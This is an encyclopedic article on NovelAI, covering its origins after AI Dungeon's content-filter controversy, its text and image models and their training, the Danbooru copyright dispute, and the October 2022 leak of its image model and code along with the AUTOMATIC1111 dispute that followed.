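# NovelAI and the 2022 leak of its image model weights

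## The company, its storytelling service and its language models

NovelAI is a subscription website where users write fiction with an AI and generate anime-style images from written descriptions. The US company Anlatan, of Wilmington, Delaware, launched it in 2021 as a writing tool and added the image generator in October 2022. Days later, intruders stole the company's source code and image model, and copies spread publicly within about a day. The theft is the main reason this fairly small company still comes up in discussions of AI security.

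The most valuable part of what the intruders took was neural network weights. A neural network, the kind of program behind both halves of the service, turns input into output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. They are set by training, in which the network repeatedly makes a prediction, such as the next word in a passage, and the training program compares it with the real word and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Anyone with the weights and code to run them has a working copy of the model. The file that stores the weights is called a checkpoint. At the usual two bytes per weight, a model with 6 billion weights takes up about 12 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

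Training a language model from scratch takes a great deal of text and computing time. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, takes a small fraction of both. A general model fine-tuned on novels keeps its grammar and knowledge of the world and learns the conventions of fiction.

Developers also differ in whether they release the weights. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send in text and get text back. An open-weight model is one that anyone may download, run and fine-tune. Some models are both. The game company Latitude, for example, offers AI Dungeon's *Nova-70B-Llama-3.3* as a download and also hosts it for players who don't want to run it themselves. The developer of a hosted model can change the rules of use at any time, and NovelAI was created because one developer did.

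### AI Dungeon and its filter

In December 2019 Latitude, a young Utah startup, released AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. The game first ran on a model that OpenAI had published openly. From July 2020 it ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service. OpenAI made most GPT-3 customers filter out profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Many players used the game to write erotica. The model also produced sexual scenes unprompted, and players noticed early on that these sometimes included children.

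In the spring of 2021 OpenAI told Latitude to act. OpenAI said a new monitoring system had shown that some players were prompting stories about sexual encounters with children. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Wired, "This is not the future for AI that any of us want." Latitude gave a different account of the beginning in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology, writing that it had noticed such stories among those players were publishing and had contacted OpenAI first. It agreed with the ban that followed but objected to the terms. It wrote that "the risk of getting shut down was real" and that it could either adopt OpenAI's filters, which would also have blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence, or write its own in a very short time.

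Latitude wrote its own filter and turned it on without notice on April 26. It immediately began flagging harmless text. Players reported that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop". One player told Vice, for *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, that the filter had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after a swear word appeared. In another story, the player said, it stopped their character, a mother, from hugging her children goodbye.

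A false alarm could also lead staff to read a player's private story. Latitude said that its staff reviewed flagged private stories and, if a flag looked correct, might read the user's other stories. Nick Walton, its chief executive, told Vice that this happened in "very few cases". The players whom reporters interviewed mostly accepted that the company had to police some content, but they objected to strangers reading private fiction, some of it sexual and some of it close to a diary. One had used the game to deal with memories of childhood sexual assault, and compared the news to finding a hidden camera in the bedroom. A security flaw that came to light in the same weeks showed that outsiders could also get at players' stories. The person who found it downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April, checked a sample of 188,000, and found words suggesting explicit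 sex in 31 percent of them.

The game's Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8, had dropped to 2.6 when Utah Business reported on the dispute about three weeks after the filter took effect.

Latitude later admitted that an algorithm had wrongly banned players. It also admitted that players had found unsafe material in the data it used to fine-tune its model, and that it had then found that OpenAI's base model was trained on such material too. As a result, the game had banned some people for passages that the AI wrote. Latitude stopped human review of stories in August 2021. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* records that Latitude also agreed a new arrangement with OpenAI that month, under which text that triggered OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own, slower models and the player could keep playing.

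On May 27, 2021, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' private stories on the message board 4chan. Its account, AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, traces them to one contractor at Taskup, a firm used by OpenAI's data-labelling vendor. The contractor was labelling text to help OpenAI learn to detect sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI had passed on the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. The contractor also claimed to hold details that could identify a player, but never published them. Latitude blames its delay in telling players on its lawyers and on OpenAI's insistence on approving announcements. All of this is Latitude's version, including what it reports of OpenAI's own investigation.

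### What NovelAI promised

Utah Business's reporter watched the Discord chat server for NovelAI, an emerging rival to Latitude, grow from no members to over 6,000 within days of Latitude's first statement. NovelAI did not yet have even an early test version.

Published dates for NovelAI's start appear to conflict. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents machines to NovelAI and so has an interest in the story, puts the official launch in late April 2021 and says the team had a working prototype within two days of joining forces. NovelAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives June 16 for the open beta, the first version subscribers could use. NovelAI's *Celebrating 3 Years of Imagined Worlds* (2024) dates both the service and the Anlatan team from that day. The simplest reading is that a group announced the project in April and opened the service in June, and that the company counts its age from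 the opening, although people were clearly working on it earlier. According to CoreWeave, the service had 40,000 registered users within about three months, more than 10,000 of them paying. Subscriptions now cost $10, $15 or $25 a month.

NovelAI offered people leaving AI Dungeon encrypted stories, few limits on content, and a way to load their old adventures and continue them. It could keep content limits few because it built on open-weight models and ran them on machines it controlled, so OpenAI could not impose a filter or send samples to a labelling firm.

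The encryption depends on keys that the company does not hold. According to *Privacy and Security*, an unofficial user guide, logging in produces an authentication token, which identifies the user to the server, and an encryption key. The key opens a keystore, an encrypted file that contains a separate key for each story, and all decryption happens on the user's device. The server keeps only encrypted stories, so neither a thief who copied its disks nor a curious employee could read them. NovelAI cannot recover them either, so a user who forgets the password and resets it permanently loses every story on the server.

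This encryption protects stories in storage. To continue a story, the model needs the actual words, so the browser sends the relevant text to the server in readable form. The connection protects the text from outsiders on the way, but it is plain text on the server, which runs on hardware that CoreWeave provides. NovelAI states that it neither stores nor logs this text. ChemicalSkylines (2022), in *You are not being tracked*, an entry on a site where volunteers grade terms of service, quoted the clause: "We do not log the content of your requests without your explicit consent." Users have to trust NovelAI to follow this policy, which they don't have to do for the encrypted archive.

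Latitude, which keeps its players' keys on its own servers, thinks that storing them on players' devices adds little protection. It argues on an AI Dungeon help page that every AI service must receive plain text sooner or later, and that thousands of its players would have permanently lost their stories if the keys had been on their devices. The events of 2021 only partly support this view. If players had held their own keys, the person who downloaded the adventures through the security flaw would have got unreadable text. But the keys would not have prevented the leak involving the Taskup contractor, who worked from text that OpenAI already had. NovelAI's protection against that kind of leak was running the model itself.

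The freedom is harder to defend than the privacy. If nobody at the company can read the stories, nobody there can notice when a user writes sexual stories about children, the material that started the dispute. Weiss and Sternlicht (2024), in *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, asked academics about this problem on other unmoderated role-play services, not NovelAI. Paul Bleakley, who studies online sexual abuse of minors at the University of New Haven, feared that such chatbots lower "the bar of access" to real abuse. Jacob Appel, a psychiatric ethicist at Mount Sinai, thought they might protect real children by giving some people a substitute, but said it was too soon for firm conclusions. The same caution applies to Bleakley's fear. Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School expected courts to struggle to hold anyone liable for fantasies acted out at home with a computer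 when no real people were involved.

NovelAI's reply has to be inferred from its FAQ. The company cannot read private stories, users are responsible for checking what they publish, and a person reviews every picture submitted to Explore, its public gallery. Scrutiny therefore begins at publication. This answers the demand that staff read stories, but it does not explain why the model should have no limits on what it writes. The server handles unencrypted text during generation, so a program there could refuse certain continuations without anyone reading the story. Latitude eventually did roughly this with AI Dungeon. Under its policy, *How does content moderation work?*, it never moderates unpublished single-player stories, but it stops the AI from producing text that promotes the sexual exploitation of children. The system generates several replies and shows the player one that passes the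 filter. If none passes, the player gets a notice but no penalty. NovelAI's FAQ describes no comparable limit on text. Such a filter would still make mistakes, as AI Dungeon's players have experienced, but the user would lose only a sentence and nobody would read their story.

### The language models

The specifications below come from *Models*, NovelAI's own list, except for Calliope's base model. Context length is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words of about four characters each. The model doesn't take text further back in a story into account unless the user pins it in the context.

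| Model | First release | Parameters | Starting point | Context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calliope | June 2021 | 2.7 billion | GPT-Neo | 2,048 |
| Sigurd | June 2021 | 6 billion | GPT-J | 2,048 |
| Euterpe | January 2022 | 13 billion | Fairseq | 2,048 |
| Krake | March 2022 | 20 billion | GPT-NeoX | 2,048 |
| Clio | May 2023 | 3 billion | none | 8,192 |
| Kayra | July 2023 | 13 billion | none | 8,192 |
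| Erato | September 2024 | 70 billion | Llama 3 70B | up to 8,192 |
| GLM-4.6 | October 2025 | 355 billion | used unchanged | 28,672 to 36,864 |
| Xialong | March 2026 | 355 billion | GLM-4.6 | 28,672 to 36,864 |

The company's list gives Calliope's release date as July 16, 2021, "alongside NovelAI", but July must be a mistake for June, because the list dates Sigurd, the second model, to June 16. Calliope's context length is inferred from the company's remark that Kayra has four times the context of every model before Clio.

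NovelAI made its first four models by fine-tuning models from other organisations. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX came from EleutherAI, a research collective that publishes open-weight models, and Fairseq came from Meta. NovelAI contributed the storytelling data, which CoreWeave describes as novels and short stories. Sigurd's fine-tuning used 300 million tokens. According to the FAQ, the dataset is larger than 6 gigabytes and will not be published, so outsiders cannot check which authors it includes. Users did not choose between the models on size alone. Krake was the largest of the four, but it ran slowly and did not work with the newer version of modules, the small add-ons that users train to steer a model towards a style or subject. NovelAI has since retired Krake but still offers the smaller Euterpe and Sigurd.

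NovelAI trained Clio and Kayra from scratch on a cluster of Nvidia H100 chips that it named Shoggy. It used roughly 1.6 trillion tokens for each model, more than 5,000 times the amount of text used to fine-tune Sigurd. Clio was small and fast, and Kayra used the same training method with a network four times the size.

NovelAI then returned to adapting other organizations' models. In its 2024 anniversary post, it explained that it had been working on further models of its own until Meta released Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model already trained on 15 trillion tokens, which made more sense to adapt. NovelAI planned to train it on another 400 to 500 billion tokens from Nerdstash, its private dataset, to produce Erato. NovelAI says that this extra training took more computing than all of Kayra's training, which is plausible. The computing required grows roughly with parameters multiplied by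 tokens, so a 70-billion-parameter model reaches Kayra's total after about 300 billion tokens. By the same rule, Meta had used at least thirty times as much computing on the base model as NovelAI then added. "In-house" is therefore accurate for Clio and Kayra, but for Erato it covers only the final stage of training. NovelAI also kept Meta's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, because it fitted more story into the context than NovelAI's own did.

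The newest models rely more on outside work. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, openly released GLM-4.6 at the start of October 2025, as KrASIA's *Z.ai releases open-source GLM-4.6* reported. NovelAI had added the previous version, GLM-4.5, to its site on September 25 and replaced it with GLM-4.6 on October 1. NovelAI runs GLM-4.6 without fine-tuning and warns that it may sometimes behave in undesirable ways. Xialong is NovelAI's fine-tune of GLM-4.6 on the storytelling data. NovelAI gives Xialong's release date as March 31 without a year, but the year has to be 2026 because GLM-4.6 did not exist in March 2025. The company advertises that Xialong gives truly different continuations when a user asks for another try, which it says models trained with reinforcement learning tend not to do.

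In late 2026, a subscriber can choose among Xialong, GLM-4.6, Erato and Kayra, with Euterpe and Sigurd as legacy options. Other lists are less reliable. A business directory's entry for *NovelAI*, updated in April 2026, lists a "Kayra-XL" with a 128K context, but the company's own list has no such model.

NovelAI has also published the weights of five text models it no longer runs: Calliope, Krake, Clio, and two experimental fine-tunes, Genji for Japanese and Snek for Python code. Clio is the only one the company trained from scratch. NovelAI lists no such release for Kayra, which it still sells by subscription.

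## How the image models were built, and the dispute over their training pictures

Like its text models, NovelAI's image models began with an open-weight model from another organisation. The company had research access to Stable Diffusion before the model's public release in August 2022, and on October 3 it launched its own version, NovelAI Diffusion V1. Since V4, NovelAI has built its image models without an outside base, although its newest story models rely more on outside work.

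### How Stable Diffusion makes a picture

Stable Diffusion has three parts. A text encoder, a network called CLIP, turns the prompt into numbers. A denoising network starts from a grid of random numbers and removes a little of the noise at each of a few dozen steps, guided by the encoder's numbers. The grid is a compressed version of the picture, an eighth as wide and an eighth as high, and a decoder expands it into full-size pixels. The developers trained the denoising network by adding noise to real pictures with captions and having the network predict the noise. To strengthen the prompt's effect on a new picture, the software makes each prediction both with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of the denoising network in the early versions as 860 million weights. The network is less than a third of the size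 of Calliope, NovelAI's smallest early story model, and runs on an ordinary gaming computer.

### What NovelAI changed in V1

NovelAI described its changes in a post called *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion*. The first involved the text encoder, CLIP, which passes a prompt through a stack of layers. Stable Diffusion normally uses the output of the last layer. That layer prepares the text for compression into a single summary, which helps match captions to pictures but is less useful for keeping details apart. NovelAI used the second-to-last layer instead, as Google had done in its Imagen model. One of NovelAI's test prompts was "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress". Hatsune Miku is a virtual singer with turquoise hair, and the red of the dress tended to spread to her hair and eyes, especially when the model used the last layer. NovelAI based this on its experience from test runs and gave no measurements.

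The second change allowed longer prompts. Stable Diffusion accepts 75 tokens, and a detailed list of tags soon uses them up. V1 accepts 225. The software cuts a long prompt into blocks of 75, runs each block through CLIP separately and joins the results end to end. CLIP never processes two blocks together, so it cannot relate a word in one block to a word in the next. According to *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, an anonymous user's FAQ, V3 also had a bug that made it ignore words at the joins between blocks until NovelAI fixed it in December 2023.

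The third change, aspect ratio bucketing, had the most influence outside the company. Image models train on pictures in batches, and all the pictures in a batch must have the same dimensions, so developers usually cut a square out of the middle of each one. Models trained on these squares often generate people without heads or feet. Cropping can also make a caption false, since a picture tagged "crown" may no longer contain one.

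NovelAI instead sorted its pictures into "buckets" of similar shape and drew each batch from a single bucket. To make the list of buckets, its program goes through widths from 256 to 1,024 pixels in steps of 64. For each width, it picks the largest height, up to 1,024 pixels, that keeps the area within 512×768 pixels. It then repeats this with width and height swapped, and adds a 512×512 bucket.

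A picture 1,000 pixels wide and 2,000 high has a width-to-height ratio of 0.5. If heights also go in steps of 64, the closest buckets are 384×896, with a ratio of 0.429, and 448×832, with a ratio of 0.538. The program picks the second, which is nearer, shrinks the picture to 448×896, and trims 64 rows from the height, or about 7%. A square crop would have removed half the picture. Most pictures fit better than this one, since NovelAI reports that the trimming usually removes fewer than 32 pixels.

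NovelAI also retrained the decoder to draw anime textures, especially eyes. It developed hypernetworks, which are small add-on networks that change a model's output without changing its weights.

The company published the method and released its bucketing code under the permissive MIT licence. Nine months after V1's launch, Stability AI used bucketing for SDXL, its larger successor to Stable Diffusion. In the SDXL paper, Podell and colleagues call the technique "common practice" and cite NovelAI's post for it. So at least one of V1's methods reached other developers through ordinary publication, and they did not need the stolen code to learn it.

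### The Danbooru dispute

These changes made V1 easier to steer, but its ability to draw anime came from its training pictures. Around the launch, NovelAI's official Twitter account confirmed to a user that the pictures came from Danbooru, an anime picture site started in 2005. Most of its content is fan art, according to Fanlore's *Danbooru*, and its users tag every picture with the series, the characters, the artist and many visual details. These tags make far better captions than the stray text that accompanies pictures on the web.

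NovelAI probably also used Danbooru users' judgements of quality to train its model. On launch day, ainiwaffles, NovelAI's community manager on Reddit, told a user that the word "masterpiece" in a prompt made the model draw on higher-quality data. The FAQ's author thinks NovelAI derived such quality labels from the scores Danbooru's users give to pictures.

Many of the pictures were reposts that users had copied from Twitter and from Pixiv, a Japanese illustration site, often without asking the artist. By October 5 Danbooru had published a statement in Japanese saying that it had no connection with NovelAI and neither endorsed nor condoned the company's actions. Artists had little reason to take comfort from this, since Danbooru itself was hosting the reposts.

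Rumours spread on Japanese Twitter that the generator simply copied human drawings from the internet. Virginia Hilton, another NovelAI community manager, told Nieman Lab that she thought the anger came from how accurately the model could imitate anime styles. That may explain why this model caused more alarm than earlier ones, but it leaves out two explicit complaints, that NovelAI had not asked the artists and that it was charging for the result.

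Skeb, a Japanese site where customers commission drawings, did not allow AI tools at all. Its founder, known as Narugami, pointed out on October 5 that its terms had said so since 2018. Pixiv, another Japanese art site, said it was not considering a complete ban, and it later required labels on AI pictures and let users filter them out. By October 13, Pixiv had 2,111 works tagged #NovelAI. Some of the reaction was good-humoured. *Japanese Art, Content Sites Tighten Policies Around AI-Generated Art* (Morrissy, 2022) described a craze for AI pictures of anime characters eating ramen with their hands, which human artists then parodied.

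The first argument in NovelAI's defence is that training adjusts a model's weights rather than storing pictures. Public figures for V3 allow a rough check. Its denoising network has 2.6 billion weights, about 5 gigabytes at two bytes each, and NovelAI trained it on about 6 million pictures. That is under 900 bytes per picture, far too little to store most of them. A network can still memorise particular pictures, especially ones that occur many times in the data, but it mostly learns how artists usually draw eyes, hair and cloth. Human artists learn this from one another too, and copyright does not protect a style. Much of Danbooru's fan art also shows characters that belong to someone other than the artist.

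This is a good answer to the charge of copying but a weaker one to the charge of unfairness, which a user called anon7631 put well in ainiwaffles' launch thread. anon7631 did not accept that training was plagiarism. But artists had posted the pictures, volunteers had tagged them, and Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion, all for free, so anon7631 thought a model made from them should be equally open. Another user replied that anyone who thought so little of NovelAI's labour should do the work themselves. anon7631 asked how that labour could exceed the work of drawing every training picture. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't establish that the model must be free. Running it on rented chips costs money, and Stability AI already published its weights while charging for a hosted service, which is roughly what anon7631 wanted NovelAI to do.

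### Where the law stands

Japan amended its Copyright Act in 2018 to permit the use of protected works for data analysis, including machine learning, even for commercial purposes. The lawyer Kosuke Terauchi pointed this out during the dispute. However, the permission does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. A generated picture can also infringe copyright if it closely resembles a particular work, even if the training was lawful.

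NovelAI is an American company, and the United States has no comparable rule. American courts decide case by case whether a use is "fair", weighing factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. American artists have sued over Stable Diffusion itself. In an early order, the judge found their complaint "defective in many respects" and largely granted the defendants' requests to dismiss it. The Center for Art Law reports that he allowed the artists to rewrite the complaint and let their central claim of direct infringement proceed. The order did not decide whether training was fair use.

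The question is still open in late 2026. According to the Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026), two California judges found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, though one of them said such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against a company that had trained a rival legal search tool on Westlaw's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. Anthropic separately paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books.

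NovelAI sells pictures of the kind the artists sell, which bears on market harm, and many of its training pictures came from unauthorised reposts. Both facts could count against it. The comparison with pirated books is imperfect because most of the artists had put the originals online for anyone to view.

### V2 and V3

The dispute did not slow the company's image work. Some entries below give an earliest or latest possible date instead of a month, based on what NovelAI and its users had at the time.

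| Model | Released | Outside starting model | Weights published by NovelAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | October 2022 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | yes |
| V2 | by November 2023 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | yes |
| V3 | November 2023 | SDXL | none listed |
| V4 | after September 2024 | none | none listed |
| V4.5 | by June 2026 | none | none listed |
| V5 | by November 2026 | none | none listed |

V2 kept V1's design and raised the default portrait size from 512×768 to 832×1,216 pixels. NovelAI made larger changes in V3, building it on SDXL and correcting a fault, inherited from Stable Diffusion, that made very dark and very bright pictures almost impossible.

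The fault lies in the noise schedule, the list of 1,000 noise levels at which the network trains. The noisiest level should be pure noise, because generation starts from pure noise. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, calculated that Stable Diffusion's noisiest level is 0.068 times the picture plus 0.998 times the noise.

That looks like static, but the picture's average brightness and colour survive in it. A 512×512 picture is compressed to a 64×64 grid, with 4,096 values in each channel. Random noise nearly cancels out when averaged over that many values, leaving a typical error of 1/64, or about 0.016. If the picture's average lies one unit below the middle, what remains of the picture lowers the average of the mixture by 0.068, more than four times the typical error. The network therefore learns to take overall brightness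 from the average of its input. When a user generates a picture, the input is pure noise with an average near zero, so the network produces a medium-bright picture even if the user asks for solid black.

The fix is a schedule with zero terminal SNR, meaning that the signal-to-noise ratio at the last level is zero. Lin and colleagues leave the amount of picture at the first level unchanged, set it to zero at the last, and rescale the levels between. But when the input is only noise, a network that has to predict the noise can simply copy its input, so it learns nothing about pictures.

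Developers avoid this with v-prediction, which changes what the network predicts. If the mixture is *a* × picture + *b* × noise, the target is *a* × noise − *b* × picture. At pure noise, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so the target is the picture with its sign reversed, and the network has only the prompt to predict it from. When there is hardly any noise, the target is almost entirely the noise. The task is hard at both extremes, so the network learns something at every noise level.

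Lin and colleagues tested their corrections by training Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on the same data, once with the corrections and once without. The corrected model did modestly better on a standard measure of how closely generated pictures match real ones, scoring 21.66 against 22.96, where lower is better. It could also produce solid black and white backgrounds, which the uncorrected model could not.

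*Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) links the same fault to picture size. Doubling a picture's width and height gives four times as many values to average over, which halves the typical error in the average. The picture leaking through the noise then stands out twice as clearly, and hiding it again takes twice as much noise. Stability AI's SDXL makes pictures twice as wide and high as the original model's, but Stability AI left the maximum noise at 14.6 times the picture's own typical variation. The report shows limbs close to the viewer losing their shape at that setting and regaining it when the maximum is doubled.

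The rule is an upper bound because it assumes that a bigger picture contains no new information. V3's schedule in principle rises to infinite noise, but NovelAI's software stops at 20,000, and the company found that somewhere between 136 and 317 was already enough at its standard size. Ossa and colleagues support these changes with sample pictures but no measured comparison, so the best numerical evidence for the central fix still comes from the earlier paper.

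The training took roughly 75,000 chip-hours on a cluster of 256 Nvidia H100s, or about 12 days if all the chips ran continuously. The network's first pictures were only noise as it adjusted to its new prediction task, but it was producing coherent ones after about half an hour. By the time of the report, V3 was generating 4.8 million pictures a day. At that rate, it generates as many pictures as it trained on in 30 hours.

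The report says that those 6 million training pictures came from "crowd-sourced platforms" and does not name Danbooru, but the user FAQ maintains that Danbooru was still the only source. According to the FAQ, code from the 2022 leak indicates that NovelAI had removed artists' names from V1's captions, but V3's captions included them. Users could therefore imitate an artist by typing the name, which generally worked for artists with about 100 pictures on Danbooru. The defence that a model learns only a general style is much weaker for a product that offers individual artists' styles by name.

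A volunteer wiki in Japan, *生成AI問題に関する相談窓口* ("Advice desks for generative AI problems"), directs artists to a desk where lawyers give free advice on behalf of the government's Agency for Cultural Affairs. Its first example of a reason to call is an artist finding that their name works as a prompt in NovelAI or a similar service. In November 2024 the wiki noted that few of the people contacting the desk were creators reporting harm to themselves.

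### V4 to V5, and the release of the old weights

NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* describes V4 as trained "from the ground up", without a public base model. V4 takes prompts of about 512 tokens, accepts ordinary sentences as well as tags, and can place several characters in one picture. V4.5 is a revision of the same architecture. NovelAI reports that V5, the current model in November 2026, has a network twice the size of V4.5's and took 268,000 hours of training on Nvidia's newer, faster B200 chips. V5's chip-hours are more than three times V3's. V5 can draw up to 22 distinct characters and whole comic pages, although NovelAI had filtered comics out of V1's training data. V5 probably appeared after June 2026, because the company's fifth-anniversary post that month, NovelAI (2026), still singled out V4.5.

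The list gives neither a parameter count for these models nor the source of their pictures. Danbooru is unlikely to be the only source now, since V4.5 and V5 also generate landscapes and still lifes in a photographic style. Other organisations chose the pictures used to train the base models of V1 to V3, but NovelAI trained V4 and its successors from scratch, so it chose all of their pictures and is responsible for them.

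NovelAI has since published the weights of its retired image models. These are V1 Curated, which was trained on a smaller and cleaner set than V1 Full, V1 Full itself, V2, and an early model for furry art. NovelAI uploaded V1 Full on August 20, according to its *nai-anime-v1-full* page. The year was almost certainly 2024, because the first suggested correction to the page, TheFresh's *Update README.md*, dates from September 11, 2024.

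The release contains only the denoising network and the decoder. NovelAI directs users to the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the text encoder, which implies that it never altered that part. The company offers the weights for research and personal use. One of the two licences forbids commercial use and requires anyone who shares a modified version to do so on the same terms, which is close to the openness that anon7631 had asked for on launch day. When NovelAI released the weights, unauthorised copies of V1 had been circulating for almost two years.

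## The October 2022 breach and the spread of the leaked model

On October 6, 2022, three days after NovelAI Diffusion V1 went on sale, intruders broke into Anlatan's private code repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. NovelAI announced the breach on Twitter and confirmed that source code had leaked. By about October 7, copies of the stolen files were on public file-sharing networks. Everyone who downloads a file from such a network also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete.

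Nieman Lab reported that NovelAI had to pause its service for emergency maintenance because of a surge of visitors, largely from Japan and South Korea, and "a hacking incident". It is unclear how much of the interruption was due to the break-in.

### What the intruders took

The announcement concerned source code, but Anlatan later confirmed that a model had leaked too. In a DMCA notice that GitHub (2022) published, the company accused a user of distributing "our model and development code" and identified part of the code as its server software, hydra. Anlatan's representative swore under penalty of perjury that the notice was accurate. The stolen files also included add-on modules for the image model.

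The notice doesn't mention the story models or any customer data. The encryption of users' stored stories would have protected those, but nothing else.

As of December 2022, Anlatan had not disclosed how the intruders got in. GitHub rejects ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes, and V1's denoising network alone takes up about 1.7 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Anlatan must have kept the weights in separate storage, either GitHub's service for large files or another system, and the intruders reached that as well. They may have found a password or access key in the code, but this is a guess.

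### Hypernetworks

Many people who downloaded the model ran it with the Web UI, a free program by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111 that runs Stable Diffusion on a home computer. AUTOMATIC1111's *Stable Diffusion web UI* (2022) lists support for graphics cards with only 4 gigabytes of memory. V1 kept Stable Diffusion's basic design, so the program could load it much like any other checkpoint. The stolen modules were harder to use because they were hypernetworks, which work only if the program inserts them at the right points in the model's calculations.

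Those points are in the cross-attention layers, where the denoising network takes in information from the prompt. Each region of the picture has a list of numbers called a query, and each token of the prompt has two lists, a key and a value. The network compares the region's query with every key to score each token's relevance. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values. If "red" gets a share of 0.7 and "dress" gets 0.3, the region receives 0.7 × the value for "red" plus 0.3 × the value for "dress".

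A hypernetwork changes the keys and values before this calculation. The new keys change which words affect a region, and the new values change what those words contribute. A module trained on watercolours could make "tree" add soft edges and paper texture without changing the main model's weights.

A NovelAI developer known as Kurumuz began work on hypernetworks in 2021 to improve the modules for the story models. For images, the company first tried a simpler method that learns only a new input for the model, but this could not hold enough information. NovelAI reported that hypernetworks did as well as fine-tuning or better in some cases, especially with few training examples, though it gave no measurements. It also noted that David Ha and colleagues had used the name in 2016 for a different technique, in which one network generates or modifies another's weights.

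### The AUTOMATIC1111 dispute

Within days of the leak, the Web UI gained support for hypernetworks, which allowed it to run the stolen modules. By October 11 users could also train their own, according to *新闻* ("News"), a Chinese-language log of developments around the program. The log's entry for that day describes a new setting that brought the Web UI's pictures closer to those from NovelAI's official service.

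Moderators of Stability AI's Discord server for Stable Diffusion users asked AUTOMATIC1111 to remove the hypernetwork support, because NovelAI's core developers believed the code must be connected to the stolen source. AUTOMATIC1111 refused, saying that the code was original and that hypernetworks were not unique to the leaked model. The moderators then banned the developer from the server.

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, took responsibility for the ban in a question session that month, transcribed in imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*. He praised the Web UI but cited "a very strict no-support policy for stolen code" and warned that using leaked code could expose members to legal liability. Stability AI's own weights had leaked after it shared them with academics, which helps explain why he called the matter sensitive. He denied any commercial partnership with NovelAI and said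 no money passed between the companies. He added that AUTOMATIC1111 could appeal but had not done so.

Mostaque also said that NovelAI had been about to open-source its improvements when the theft occurred, and that he believed the release was planned for the following week. NovelAI published its methods and bucketing code soon after the leak. It is much less likely to have planned to give away V1's weights, since it had only just begun selling access to them and did not release them until 2024.

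AUTOMATIC1111 denied stealing anything and said that the disputed function had been public since December 21, 2021. The developer also accused NovelAI of using code from the Web UI, which turned out to be true. By Mostaque's account, NovelAI admitted the copying, removed the code as soon as it was told, and apologised.

Mostaque called the Web UI "not open source" but later in the same answer referred to the copied code as AGPL code. The AGPL, the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License* (2007), is an open-source licence. It lets anyone use and change a program, even commercially, but a company that runs a modified version as an online service must offer its users that version's source code.

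The Web UI almost certainly had no licence in October 2022. The line "Now with a license!" first appeared in its feature list in January 2023, and the accompanying AGPL file has a 2023 copyright date. The developer of AI Horde, a volunteer image-generation network, also recalls in *AI Horde's AGPL3 hordelib receives DMCA take-down from hlky* that the Web UI had no licence early on. Mostaque may have been thinking of an earlier version, since a commenter in *License discussion*, on a related project's page, remembered AUTOMATIC1111 choosing a licence and then removing it.

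Without a licence, ordinary copyright applied and NovelAI had no permission to put the code in a paid product. The AGPL would have allowed this only if NovelAI offered users the source of its modified program, which it did not do.

Mostaque thought the two cases differed because NovelAI had withdrawn the code and apologised, while AUTOMATIC1111 had done neither. This distinction holds only if AUTOMATIC1111 had also copied something, which was in dispute. Mostaque said he had seen messages that were not public, so outsiders cannot fully check his judgement.

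AUTOMATIC1111's defence is also incomplete. Both programs were built on Stable Diffusion's published code, so an old public function could explain why parts of them matched. It could not explain the parts that handled NovelAI's image modules, because those modules did not exist in 2021. But a programmer could have written those parts without seeing NovelAI's code, since the names and dimensions of the arrays in a module file reveal most of the module's structure. The charge of copying therefore remains unproven.

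The claim that AUTOMATIC1111 helped people use stolen modules is harder to dispute. The timing of the hypernetwork support and the setting for matching NovelAI's pictures both suggest it. But hypernetwork support also had a lawful use, since people could train their own hypernetworks.

The ban had little effect on the Web UI itself. On October 13, the moderators of Reddit's Stable Diffusion forum removed it from their pinned guide. But it stayed on GitHub, where Stability AI had left it alone, and AUTOMATIC1111 kept updating it.

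### How merging spread the model

By October 18 the Web UI also had a tab for merging up to three checkpoints into one. Merging two models of the same design means averaging them, weight by weight:

new weight = (1 − α)A + αB

A and B are the matching weights in the two models, and α, between 0 and 1, is the second model's share. If A is 0.20 and B is 0.40, an α of 0.25 gives a merged weight of 0.25. The calculation needs no training pictures and takes minutes on a home computer. It works well mainly when both models are fine-tunes of the same base, because their weights are then still close together.

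With α at one half, the first merge keeps 50% of V1. Merging the result equally with a second unrelated model leaves 25%, and a third such merge leaves 12.5%. These percentages apply only to what NovelAI's training changed. V1 is S + N, where S is Stable Diffusion and N is that change, and every other fine-tune is S plus its own change. After three merges, the model is therefore all of S, plus 0.125 N, plus portions of the other models' changes. The 12.5% share does not measure how closely the model's pictures resemble NovelAI's, because a small change in the weights can have a large or negligible effect on the output.

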